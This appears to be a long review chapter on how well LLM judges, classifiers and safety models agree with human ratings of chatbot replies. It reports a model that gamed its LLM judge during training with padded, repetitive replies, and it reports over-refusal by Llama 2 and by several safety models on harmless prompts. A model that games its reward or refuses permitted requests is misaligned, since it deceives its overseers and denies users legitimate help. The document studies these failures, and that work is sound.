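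The table shows some of the judges. Position bias is how far a judge's choices are from an even split between the first and second reply, with every pair judged in both orders. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which swapping the replies changed the verdict.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement without ties | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias | Flip rate on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
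| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 | 11.4% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.013 | 13.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time on MT-Bench, but its kappa was 0.51, the highest of the 21 judges. Every judge's kappa was at least 33 points below its raw agreement rate. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for.

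Chance alone can't explain a gap that large. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With three, chance agreement is lower, at one third, and the kappa would be 0.77. The rest of the gap comes from ties. The 84.9% covers only comparisons in which the person picked a winner, while kappa covers all three labels. Working backwards from the kappa gives the agreement on the full set:

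$$p_o=\kappa(1-p_e)+p_e=0.511\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 0.67$$

Including ties lowers agreement from 85% to about 67%, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 16 points. Ties account for slightly more than half of the total drop. This split is approximate because the three labels may not be equally common, but results on RewardBench support it. Human labels there include no ties, so chance correction alone should turn Gemini's 95.6% agreement into a kappa of 0.91, close to the actual 0.90.

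Neither 84.9% nor 0.51 summarizes agreement well. The 84.9% excludes comparisons that people found too close to call. In the 0.51, picking a winner where a person saw a tie counts as just as bad as picking the wrong winner, although the first mistake usually matters less.

The 67% is almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023, probably because MT-Bench leaves judges little room to improve. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how well people agreed with one another on the MT-Bench comparisons that had at least two human votes. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters, was 0.48. Gemini's alpha against people in the 2026 study was 0.51. The two studies used different subsets and slightly different versions of alpha, so the comparison is rough, but the best judges seem to agree with a person about as well as another person does.

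Progress is much easier to see on JudgeBench, where there is a right answer, than on MT-Bench. *JudgeBench* reported in 2024 that GPT-4o scored 57% with a standard judging prompt, close to guessing. In Norman and colleagues' test, which used a different prompt, GPT-4o scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96%. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but only from 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on the other.

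The study includes no models released after March 2026, and Norman and colleagues turned off or sharply limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it. Current judges would probably do better on questions with right answers, but a large improvement seems unlikely on MT-Bench, where the human labels are noisy.

### Position, length and self-preference

In 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the two answers were swapped, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%. The test was hard because GPT-3.5 had written both answers in each pair, and they were often nearly interchangeable. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested on ordinary MT-Bench pairs did much better but varied widely. Their position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

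A judge with almost no position bias can still change its verdicts when the replies are swapped. Swapping changed 18% of Minimax M2.7's verdicts, but its bias was only 0.020 because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. This matters most to anyone who relies on single verdicts. Most judges were less stable on harder pairs. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed after a swap, rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to about 2%.

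Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.99 over repeated runs, because it favored the same position every time. Those runs used a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. With random sampling on, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the larger Qwen3-32B gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. When the task was checking summaries for factual errors, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%.

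To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, making the answers longer but no more informative. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues instead compared the difference in length with the verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge.

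This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the bias has gone. Longer answers are sometimes better, so even a fair judge's scores could correlate somewhat with length. A judge whose scores show no correlation might be ignoring length or undervaluing completeness. The padding test separates these cases more clearly, so repeating it with current judges would be more informative than measuring the correlation.

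Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own replies, is harder to establish. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both also favored some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias exists. A proper test would require rewriting a reply in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult. Until there is better evidence, the safest precaution is a judge from a different developer than the chatbots it compares.

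### Conversations instead of test questions

MT-Bench questions are mostly requests for information or writing. Results for more conversational exchanges range from very good to almost useless.

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, studied chatbots that play a character with a given set of facts, such as a partly deaf museum guide who loves fancy tea. For each of 20 conversations, two people and two LLM judges (OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1) rated two chatbot replies and the original human reply. The correlation between a judge's ratings and a person's averaged 0.43, close to the 0.44 between the two people. BLEU's correlation with the four raters was between 0.02 and 0.15.

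On this evidence, a judge matches a person about as well as another person does, but Zhang and Traum overstate the correlations by calling them "very high". Each was calculated from 20 replies, so the true value behind a reported 0.44 could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.74. A result from *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with several participants, looks stronger. Gemma-4-31B's scores had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 with human ratings over 100 samples. But the samples came from five different models, which may have raised the correlations.

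The judge in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Claude Opus 4.5, had a harder task, comparing a model's guess at the next line of an everyday conversation with what the person really said. Its scores correlated weakly with people's for intentionality (0.34) and style (0.35), but above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. The researchers kept the latter two qualities for training a small model. To save money, they used Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, after checking that its scores on both qualities correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5.

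The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for the version that reasoned before replying. Two annotators then compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones. The untrained model won 36.5% of its comparisons, and the models trained on the judge's scores won none. They had learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns, ask needless questions and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. Penalizing length only led to other tricks. Training the model on the real replies, with no judge, brought the win rate to 47%. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge might have taken longer to exploit, but nobody trained a model against Opus 4.5.

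The weakest results come from a 2025 research contest, which Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*. Undergraduates held conversations of roughly 15 turns with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then rated them on ten qualities. The organizers' entry, Llama-3-8B with a simple prompt, had an average rank correlation of 0.17 with the students' ratings over 120 conversations, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for the two competing teams. The teams had experimented with trained regressions and classifiers as well as prompts.

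Even 0.17 overstates the agreement, because the average ignores minus signs. The organizers ignored the signs in case some entrants had scored a quality in reverse, but this also gives a judge credit for ranking conversations backwards. With the signs kept, the averages are about 0.12 for the organizers' entry and 0.06 and 0.09 for the teams. The organizers' entry did best on non-repetition (0.39) and overall quality (0.38).

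We can learn little from the contest about the best judges available, because entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organizers wanted to encourage efficient methods that don't depend on prompting the largest commercial models. The students and Llama also answered different questions. For curiosity, students said how much the chatbot had tried to get to know them, while Llama judged whether the chatbot explored the topic further. The prompt's definitions of skill and talent were almost identical.

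All the automatic evaluators favored Mistral's chatbot, which the students ranked much lower, and this disagreement is harder to excuse. Agreement among several evaluators doesn't make their rankings reliable if they all make the same error.

### One conversation at a time, or two side by side

Comparing two replies seems easier than rating one, since the judge doesn't need a stable scale. On MT-Bench, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when it compared pairs and 60% when it rated replies separately, partly because separate ratings are often equal. With ties left out, both methods reached 85%. The drawback of comparing pairs is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten chatbots to 4,950 for a hundred.

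The advantage can disappear in long conversations. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of strangers talking for 25 minutes or more, and based each conversation's success score on what the participants said afterwards. Four open models of up to about 30 billion parameters scored single conversations and compared pairs. The best correlation for single-conversation scores was 0.32.

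The researchers also turned the single scores into choices, by counting the conversation with the higher score as the winner:

| Method | Clear pairs | General pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer transcript | 83.2% | 61.3% |
| Best judge, single scores | 94.3% | 66.4% |
| Best judge, direct comparison | 91.0% | 64.8% |

Each clear pair contained a very successful conversation and a very unsuccessful one, while the conversations in the general pairs could be much closer. Direct comparison had no advantage on either kind of pair. Two of the models picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time, which left them near 50% on the general pairs. Even the best judge beat a rule that ignores what was said by only about five points on those pairs.

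The models did no better on 200 phone calls about booking or changing a flight, some handled by AI agents and some by a human agent. People agreed with one another 84% of the time on which agent handled the task better, and 87% on which sounded more human. The best judges matched people's choices 65% and 67% of the time, while always choosing the shorter call matched them 65% and 60% of the time. Human disagreement can't explain the low scores here, but larger judges might well do better.

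Züfle and colleagues also propose rescaling each judge's scores so that their mean and spread match those of human scores on 32 sample conversations. This makes scores from different judges comparable but does not change any judge's rankings.

People can find direct comparison hard too. In a pilot study, Subasic and colleagues found that annotators couldn't consistently rank one reasonable reply above another, so they asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether each reply was reasonable instead. For the deadline message, that would separate D from A, B and C, but leave those three tied.

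### What separates high agreement from low

LLM judges usually agree with people more when the questions are definite. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of chatbots that use software tools, the judge and human annotators had a kappa of 0.68 on whether the chatbot had completed the task, and 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), on practice interviews for medical students, found rank correlations of 0.09 for naturalness and 0.45 for fluency and coherence. Those figures are very uncertain because they come from only 12 conversations, and the human raters hardly agreed with one another. On a clinical checklist, the correlation was 0.82 for exercises that involved talking to a patient and no documents, but only 0.33 over all 67 recorded interviews.

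Vague-sounding qualities can also be easy to agree on. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding assistants in conversation, the judge agreed with people more on naturalness (a weighted kappa of 0.70) than on coherence (0.51). A rater can notice an unnatural phrase at once, but has to follow the whole conversation to assess its logic. The judge still ordered 84% of system pairs correctly for coherence, counting only pairs that people had rated clearly differently.

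The choice of human raters can matter more than the choice of judge. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately under the same instructions. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while the average correlation with the crowdworkers never rose above 0.05.

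Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article being summarized. The cause of this difference between the groups is unclear, partly because the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second. A developer who checked the judge against only one group would have concluded that it worked either fairly well or not at all, depending on the group.

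## Can evaluators judge tone and ethical acceptability?

The right tone for a reply depends on what the user has just said. Congratulating someone is appropriate if they just got a job, but not if they just lost one. Ethical acceptability also depends on context, since advice on landing a knockout punch is fine for a boxer but not for someone planning to attack a neighbor. Many automatic evaluators base their scores mainly on the reply's wording, which explains many of their mistakes.

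### Cheerful words and bad news

The simplest way to score tone is to use a sentiment word list that gives each word a value, say from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). The evaluator looks up the words of a reply and averages the values it finds.

- "Great! Have a wonderful day!" With "great" and "wonderful" at +3 each, the average is +3.
- "I'm so sorry. That's a terrible loss." With "sorry" at −1, "terrible" at −3 and "loss" at −2, the average is −2.

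The list ranks the cruel reply far above the kind one. Rewarding replies that match the user's mood would fix this case but cause problems in others, because an angry user rarely needs an angry reply.

Unlike word lists, classifiers learn from labelled examples. A politeness classifier might learn to recognise "please" and "could you", and an empathy classifier "I understand" and "that must be hard". If the classifier sees only the reply, it can't judge whether the tone suits the user's message, which is also a limitation of word lists. Even with the whole conversation, it may score stock phrases too highly.

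*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how warm phrases can go wrong. The researchers collected 4,125 short Japanese dialogues between patients and supporters, and had reviewers look for expressions of empathy that could do harm. In one case, a patient is angry that a doctor doesn't care about their suffering. The reply "I totally understand. You should really punch him" validates the anger and makes it worse. "I can only imagine how sad and lonely you must feel" is gentle but responds to the wrong emotion. *EmplifAI* therefore scores general empathy (whether the reply is warm and supportive), emotion-specific empathy (whether it recognizes what this patient feels) and harmlessness separately. An empathy classifier that has learned only stock phrases measures something close to general empathy.

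### How LLM judges rate empathy

An LLM judge reads the whole exchange, so it should notice that "Great!" is the wrong reply to news of a death. Rating how much empathy a reasonable reply shows is harder. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, tested this on 1,000 short mental health conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has 70,000 ratings from each judge.

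Badawi and colleagues measured agreement with two versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, while the absolute version counts it as disagreement:

$$\text{ICC}_C=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)MS_E},\qquad \text{ICC}_A=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)MS_E+\frac{k}{n}(MS_C-MS_E)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of raters and $n$ is the number of things they rate. $MS_R$ measures how much those things differ, $MS_C$ measures how much the raters' average scores differ, and $MS_E$ measures the remaining disagreement. If an expert gives three chatbots 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is 1 but absolute agreement is 0.67.

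The table gives the range over the four judges: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inflation is the judge's average rating minus the experts' average.

| Quality | Inflation | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
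| Helpfulness | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Understanding | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 |

All four judges overrated empathy. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 4.78, while the experts' averaged 3.96, so a developer who required an average of 4.5 would approve chatbots that the experts rated below that threshold. Rescaling the judge's scores to match a sample of expert ratings, as Züfle and colleagues propose, would correct this.

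The judges ranked chatbots on empathy almost as consistently as on guidance, but the empathy figures are less certain. For o4-mini, the 95% confidence interval was 0.48 to 0.95 for empathy and 0.74 to 0.98 for guidance. The intervals are wide because each coefficient was calculated from only nine points. Badawi and colleagues first averaged each source's ratings over all the conversations, so the coefficients measure how well a judge ranks chatbots, not single replies.

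The paper also gives squared errors, which appear to come from individual replies. Subtracting each judge's inflation leaves a typical error of about 0.9 points for empathy and 1.0 for guidance. On this measure, empathy was no harder to judge than guidance, but an error of almost a point is large on a five-point scale.

Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges did poorly on safety and relevance because they lack clinical expertise. A simpler explanation for safety is that the experts' average ratings for the nine language models ran only from 4.46 to 4.96, which left few differences for a judge to detect. This explains the relevance results less well, because the experts' ratings of understanding covered almost the same range as their ratings of relevance, yet three of the four judges reached a consistency of at least 0.79 on understanding.

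Agreement was much lower when researchers compared individual conversations. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StoryMI*, simulated sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two people with a background in clinical psychology rated 120 sessions, and so did two LLM judges. These are the correlations with the human ratings:

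| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Technique | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Another analysis in the paper puts GPT-5-Nano slightly lower on progress (0.36) and depth (0.33). The judges could tell to some extent whether a session was making progress, but hardly whether the counsellor sounded natural or used the method properly. The two experts agreed well on technique (weighted kappa 0.79), so noisy human ratings can't explain the result there. On naturalness, the experts gave GPT-5-Nano's sessions an average of 3.20, while GPT-5-Nano itself gave them 4.39 and GLM-5 gave them 4.81.

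The near-zero correlation for empathy may be less serious than it looks, because many scores were close to 5 and left little variation to correlate. The two judges gave GPT-5-Nano's sessions average empathy scores of 4.90 and 4.98, and the experts gave the best two chatbots 4.97 and 4.95. Those two chatbots were also the ones that asked mostly open questions, which suggests that the experts saw empathy in how a counsellor helps the client talk as well as in warm phrases. With only six chatbots, this could be a coincidence.

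Rank correlations for empathy were equally weak in the contest where students rated their own chatbot conversations. They were 0.06 for the organizers' Llama-3-8B and −0.08 and −0.12 for the two teams. With 120 conversations, none of these is distinguishable from zero. As with curiosity, the students and Llama were given different questions. Mendonça and colleagues asked students whether their conversational partner had "genuine empathy", while Llama was prompted to judge whether the chatbot demonstrated understanding and compassion. A student could find a reply compassionate and still answer no, believing that a program feels nothing.

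### From forbidden words to written principles

Evaluators of ethical acceptability differ mainly in what they treat as evidence of harm.

| Evaluator | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|
| Blocklist | The reply contains a forbidden word |
| Toxicity classifier | The wording resembles messages that people labelled offensive |
| Safety model | The reply, in its conversation, resembles training examples of a listed risk |
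| Judge with written principles | The reply, in its conversation, breaks a stated rule |

A blocklist needs few resources and is easy to inspect, but anyone can get around it by choosing different words. A toxicity classifier can recognize an insult that contains no swear word, especially if its developers look for difficult examples. Mendonça and colleagues describe a dataset for which crowdworkers wrote about 6,000 offensive messages, trying to get them past an existing classifier. But these classifiers mostly detect offensive language, so they can miss harmful content that is politely worded, such as instructions for a burglary. They also sometimes mistake a dialect for offensive language.

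Safety models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to classify users' messages and chatbots' replies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical input: instructions, a safety policy, a list of risk categories, the dialogue and the required answer format. Qwen3Guard labels the reply safe, unsafe or controversial, names the category, and marks whether the reply refuses the request. To find controversial examples for training, its developers built a strict model and a lenient one and collected the cases the two labelled differently.

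A developer can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For the 4-billion-parameter version, switching from strict to loose lowered the F1 score from 90.8 to 76.3 on Aegis, a set of labelled user messages, but raised it from 69.5 to 82.8 on another set, ToxicChat. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that are unsafe and the share of unsafe items that the model flags. The model's ability was the same in both modes, but the datasets' creators had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Part of any safety score therefore reflects how closely the model's policy matches the test's.

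Written principles state explicitly which replies are acceptable. Some recent safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a policy written by the developer, who can then change the standard without retraining the model. Principles can also guide the training data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) organizes its training data around a "constitution" of 46 policies, divided into 2,940 subcategories. An evaluator still has to interpret these rules, and it can apply them badly.

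### Polite harm and harmless alarm

An evaluator can pass a harmful reply or fail a harmless one, and making it stricter usually reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. Suppose a doctor has told a user not to drive while taking some new tablets, and the user asks a chatbot whether a short trip would be all right. The reply "Of course! You'll be fine. Enjoy the drive!" is friendly, sycophantic and dangerous, but it contains nothing that a blocklist or toxicity classifier would flag. An evaluator makes the opposite mistake if it fails "You can kill the frozen program from the task manager" because of the word "kill".

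A safety model can flag safe replies and pass unsafe ones if it judges the user's message instead of the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their model on pairs of replies to the same message, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, while random guessing would get 25%. A model that judges only the user's message gives both replies the same verdict, so it always gets one wrong. The training data had encouraged this shortcut. In 98% of the unsafe replies, the harm began with the first word, so the model seldom needed the rest of the reply to classify it.

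Lenin and colleagues then trained the model on 106,043 more replies, about half of them safe. In about half of the unsafe replies, the harm began partway through. After training, they averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Average F1 on six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, with 38% fewer false alarms. They labeled replies by content alone, so a reply that opened with a refusal but then gave the dangerous instructions counted as unsafe.

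*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for false alarms with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and "What's the best way to gut a fish?" It also includes 200 unsafe questions to detect models that accept everything. Many of these differ from a safe question by only a word or two, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process.

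The original test was for chatbots. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its standard instructions fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a harmless context such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were too sensitive to particular words. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that human and automated judges may also flag a harmless request because of a keyword.

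Researchers now use the questions to test safety models as well, and recent ones do much better than Llama 2 did:

- Arbiter, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe questions. It writes a short argument for each verdict before choosing one.
- LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), does similar reasoning without writing it out and flagged 4.0%. On 250 questions, that is a difference of two.
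- The model in *IndicGuard* (2026), built for Indian languages, flagged none of the safe questions but handled only 59% of the unsafe ones correctly.

Safety models that do well on XSTest can still flag many harmless prompts elsewhere. In *Exstill* (2026), four safety models scored between 90.6 and 94.9 on XSTest. On another set of harmless prompts, the *Exstill* model flagged 9.8% and the other three flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one safety model blocked 76% to 81% of harmless requests chosen to be difficult. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to prepare for its style of question.

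For scoring replies, a later version of XSTest labels chatbots' answers to the questions. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on this version and on SafeRLHF, a set of question-answer pairs with human safety labels:

| Safety model | XSTest replies | SafeRLHF replies |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 94.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict) | 92.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 89.8 | 45.2 |
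| Llama Guard 4 12B | 88.9 | 42.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 83.0 | 52.6 |

*RealGuard* (2026) gives nearly the same figures for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Different ideas of what is unsafe may explain some of the drop on SafeRLHF. Even so, a developer who looked only at XSTest would badly overestimate how well these models match SafeRLHF's human labels.

### Other languages and local norms

The contest that Mendonça and colleagues ran also had a safety task. Entrants' models gave each chatbot reply a risk score, and the organizers measured each model's area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One set of replies covered general harms in eight languages, and the other covered local norms and laws from 50 countries.

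| Entry | Multilingual set | Cultural set |
|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 0.965 | 0.483 |
| Team 2 | 0.852 | 0.483 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (organizers) | 0.810 | 0.513 |

The multilingual result shows that a fairly small model can recognize familiar kinds of harm in several languages. On local norms, all three entries did no better than random guessing. With 437 replies, chance alone can easily move a result by 0.05 in either direction, so there is no good evidence that Llama Guard did better than the others on the cultural set, although Mendonça and colleagues call it superior and suggest that the teams' training made their models lose cultural knowledge.

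The labels on both sets may also be unreliable. For the cultural set, GPT-4o labelled which breaches of a norm were safety matters and whether each reply committed one. A single annotator, a graduate student in computational linguistics, checked the test labels, but few people could do that reliably for 50 countries. In one part of the multilingual set, the human check covered only replies that GPT-4o had labelled unsafe, so any harmful reply that GPT-4o missed kept the label "safe". An entry could therefore score well partly by making the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

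A mismatch in definitions may matter as much as the labels. The contest defined unsafe replies by seven hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. Training a safety model on that list does not teach it to flag a gift or gesture that is offensive in one country but not in another. Giving the judge the relevant local norm in writing might help more than further training on general hazards.

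### Which safety rules to trust

When an evaluator applies several written rules, someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to set the weights without fitting them to human choices. They had Llama-3-70B rate replies from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, including ones on privacy and discrimination. The replies came from about 70,000 preference pairs, so the researchers could check how often the reply people preferred got the higher rating on each rule.

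They then measured how widely each rule's ratings were spread, using entropy:

$$H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z)$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of replies that got rating $z$ on rule $k$. Entropy is zero if every reply gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. It measures the spread of one model's ratings across many replies, not disagreement between raters. Ratings on rules with higher entropy predicted people's choices less accurately. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other.

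ENCORE turns this into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ, normally 2, controls how strongly the formula penalizes entropy. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 1 and 3, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. A reward model learns to predict the ten ratings for a reply, and the final score is their weighted sum.

On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE picked the right reply in 88.5% of pairs, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random weights. With a different base model, ENCORE got 83.1% and equal weights got 77.7%. In the main experiment, most of the gain came from requests that a chatbot should decline. On XSTest's harmless questions, which a chatbot should answer, accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 72.4%. A plain Bradley-Terry reward model got 13.6% of those pairs right, so it usually scored the needless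 refusal higher. GPT-4o, as an LLM judge, got 95.6%.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that widely spread ratings resemble random guessing. Some probably do, since a rule about privacy has little bearing on a reply to the deadline message, and a judge forced to apply it may pick almost any number. But ratings can also be widely spread without guesswork. If a rule's ratings were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 for good replies and from 0 to 0.5 for bad ones, its entropy would be as high as possible and its accuracy perfect. The paper's mathematical argument excludes this case by assuming that a rule with maximum entropy doesn't rate the better reply higher. The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore an empirical finding about these rules and datasets, and a developer with different rules should check it before relying on it.

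The weights also don't reflect how serious a breach would be. If ratings for a rule against a rare but grave harm vary widely, that rule could count for less than a rule against mild rudeness.

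## Can evaluators tell a useful tangent from an irrelevant reply?

A reply that doesn't answer the question may still be a good one. Three cases are easy to confuse:

- An indirect answer leaves the listener to work out the connection. If a host invites a friend to a party and the friend says "I have an exam tomorrow", the answer is no.
- A useful change of subject leaves the question because something else matters more. C ("Is this the third time this month?") turns from today's deadline to the habit of moving deadlines.
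- An irrelevant reply has no sensible connection with the conversation. D ("Your other tasks can wait in Paris") mentions tasks, but nothing the user wrote explains Paris.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of indirect answers in 1975. He argued that people normally assume their conversation partners are cooperating, which includes following the maxim "Be relevant." The host therefore assumes that the friend's remark is relevant, even though it seems to ignore the invitation, and looks for a link and finds one. The same search works for C, because a third change in a month would be worth raising with the boss, but it fails for D unless the user has a trip to Paris planned. Relevance therefore depends on what the speakers know as well as on their words.

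*Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) credits Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson with the main later theory, which explains relevance by cognitive effect and cognitive cost. Roughly, a remark is more relevant if it changes the listener's thinking more and takes less effort to understand. On this view, C could be more relevant than A ("Ask your boss which tasks can wait") if C makes the user notice a pattern.

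Most automatic evaluators define relevance more narrowly. *Relevance in Dialogue* (Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, 2022) gives the common definition, which is that a relevant reply is on-topic with the immediately preceding conversation. FED scores a reply by how likely certain stock remarks are to follow it, and treats "Why are you changing the topic?" as a sign of irrelevance. Under such definitions, changing the subject counts against a reply even when the change helps the user.

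### Bad examples drawn at random

To learn what irrelevance looks like, a trained metric needs examples of irrelevant replies. Developers usually do what USR's did and pair each conversation with a reply from a different one, called a random negative. The metric outputs a probability $p$ that a reply $r$ belongs to the conversation $c$, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(c,r_{\text{true}})-\log\big(1-p(c,r_{\text{random}})\big)$$

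The loss is low when the metric gives the true reply a probability near 1 and the random one a probability near 0. Since a random reply is usually about something else, the metric can keep the loss low mostly by checking whether the topics match. It may then score D, which is about tasks and waiting, above C, which has no words about work.

Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tested this weakness in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. They built a dataset, DailyDialog++, from everyday conversations written for learners of English. For each of 11,429 conversations, annotators wrote five good replies and five trick replies, which reuse words or themes from the conversation but don't fit it. In one conversation, someone calls push-ups "a piece of cake" and boasts of doing 30 a minute. One good reply is "Start your timer, here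 we go", and one trick reply is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

The researchers trained several metrics on different kinds of bad replies. The table shows how often three of them correctly separated good replies from bad ones. Guessing would score 50%. RUBER-Large and BERT+DNN are earlier designs, and DEB is the researchers' own metric, which they had first trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges.

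| Metric | Bad examples in training | Good or random reply | Good or trick reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | Trick | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | Trick | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| BERT+DNN | Trick | 60.5% | 87.7% |

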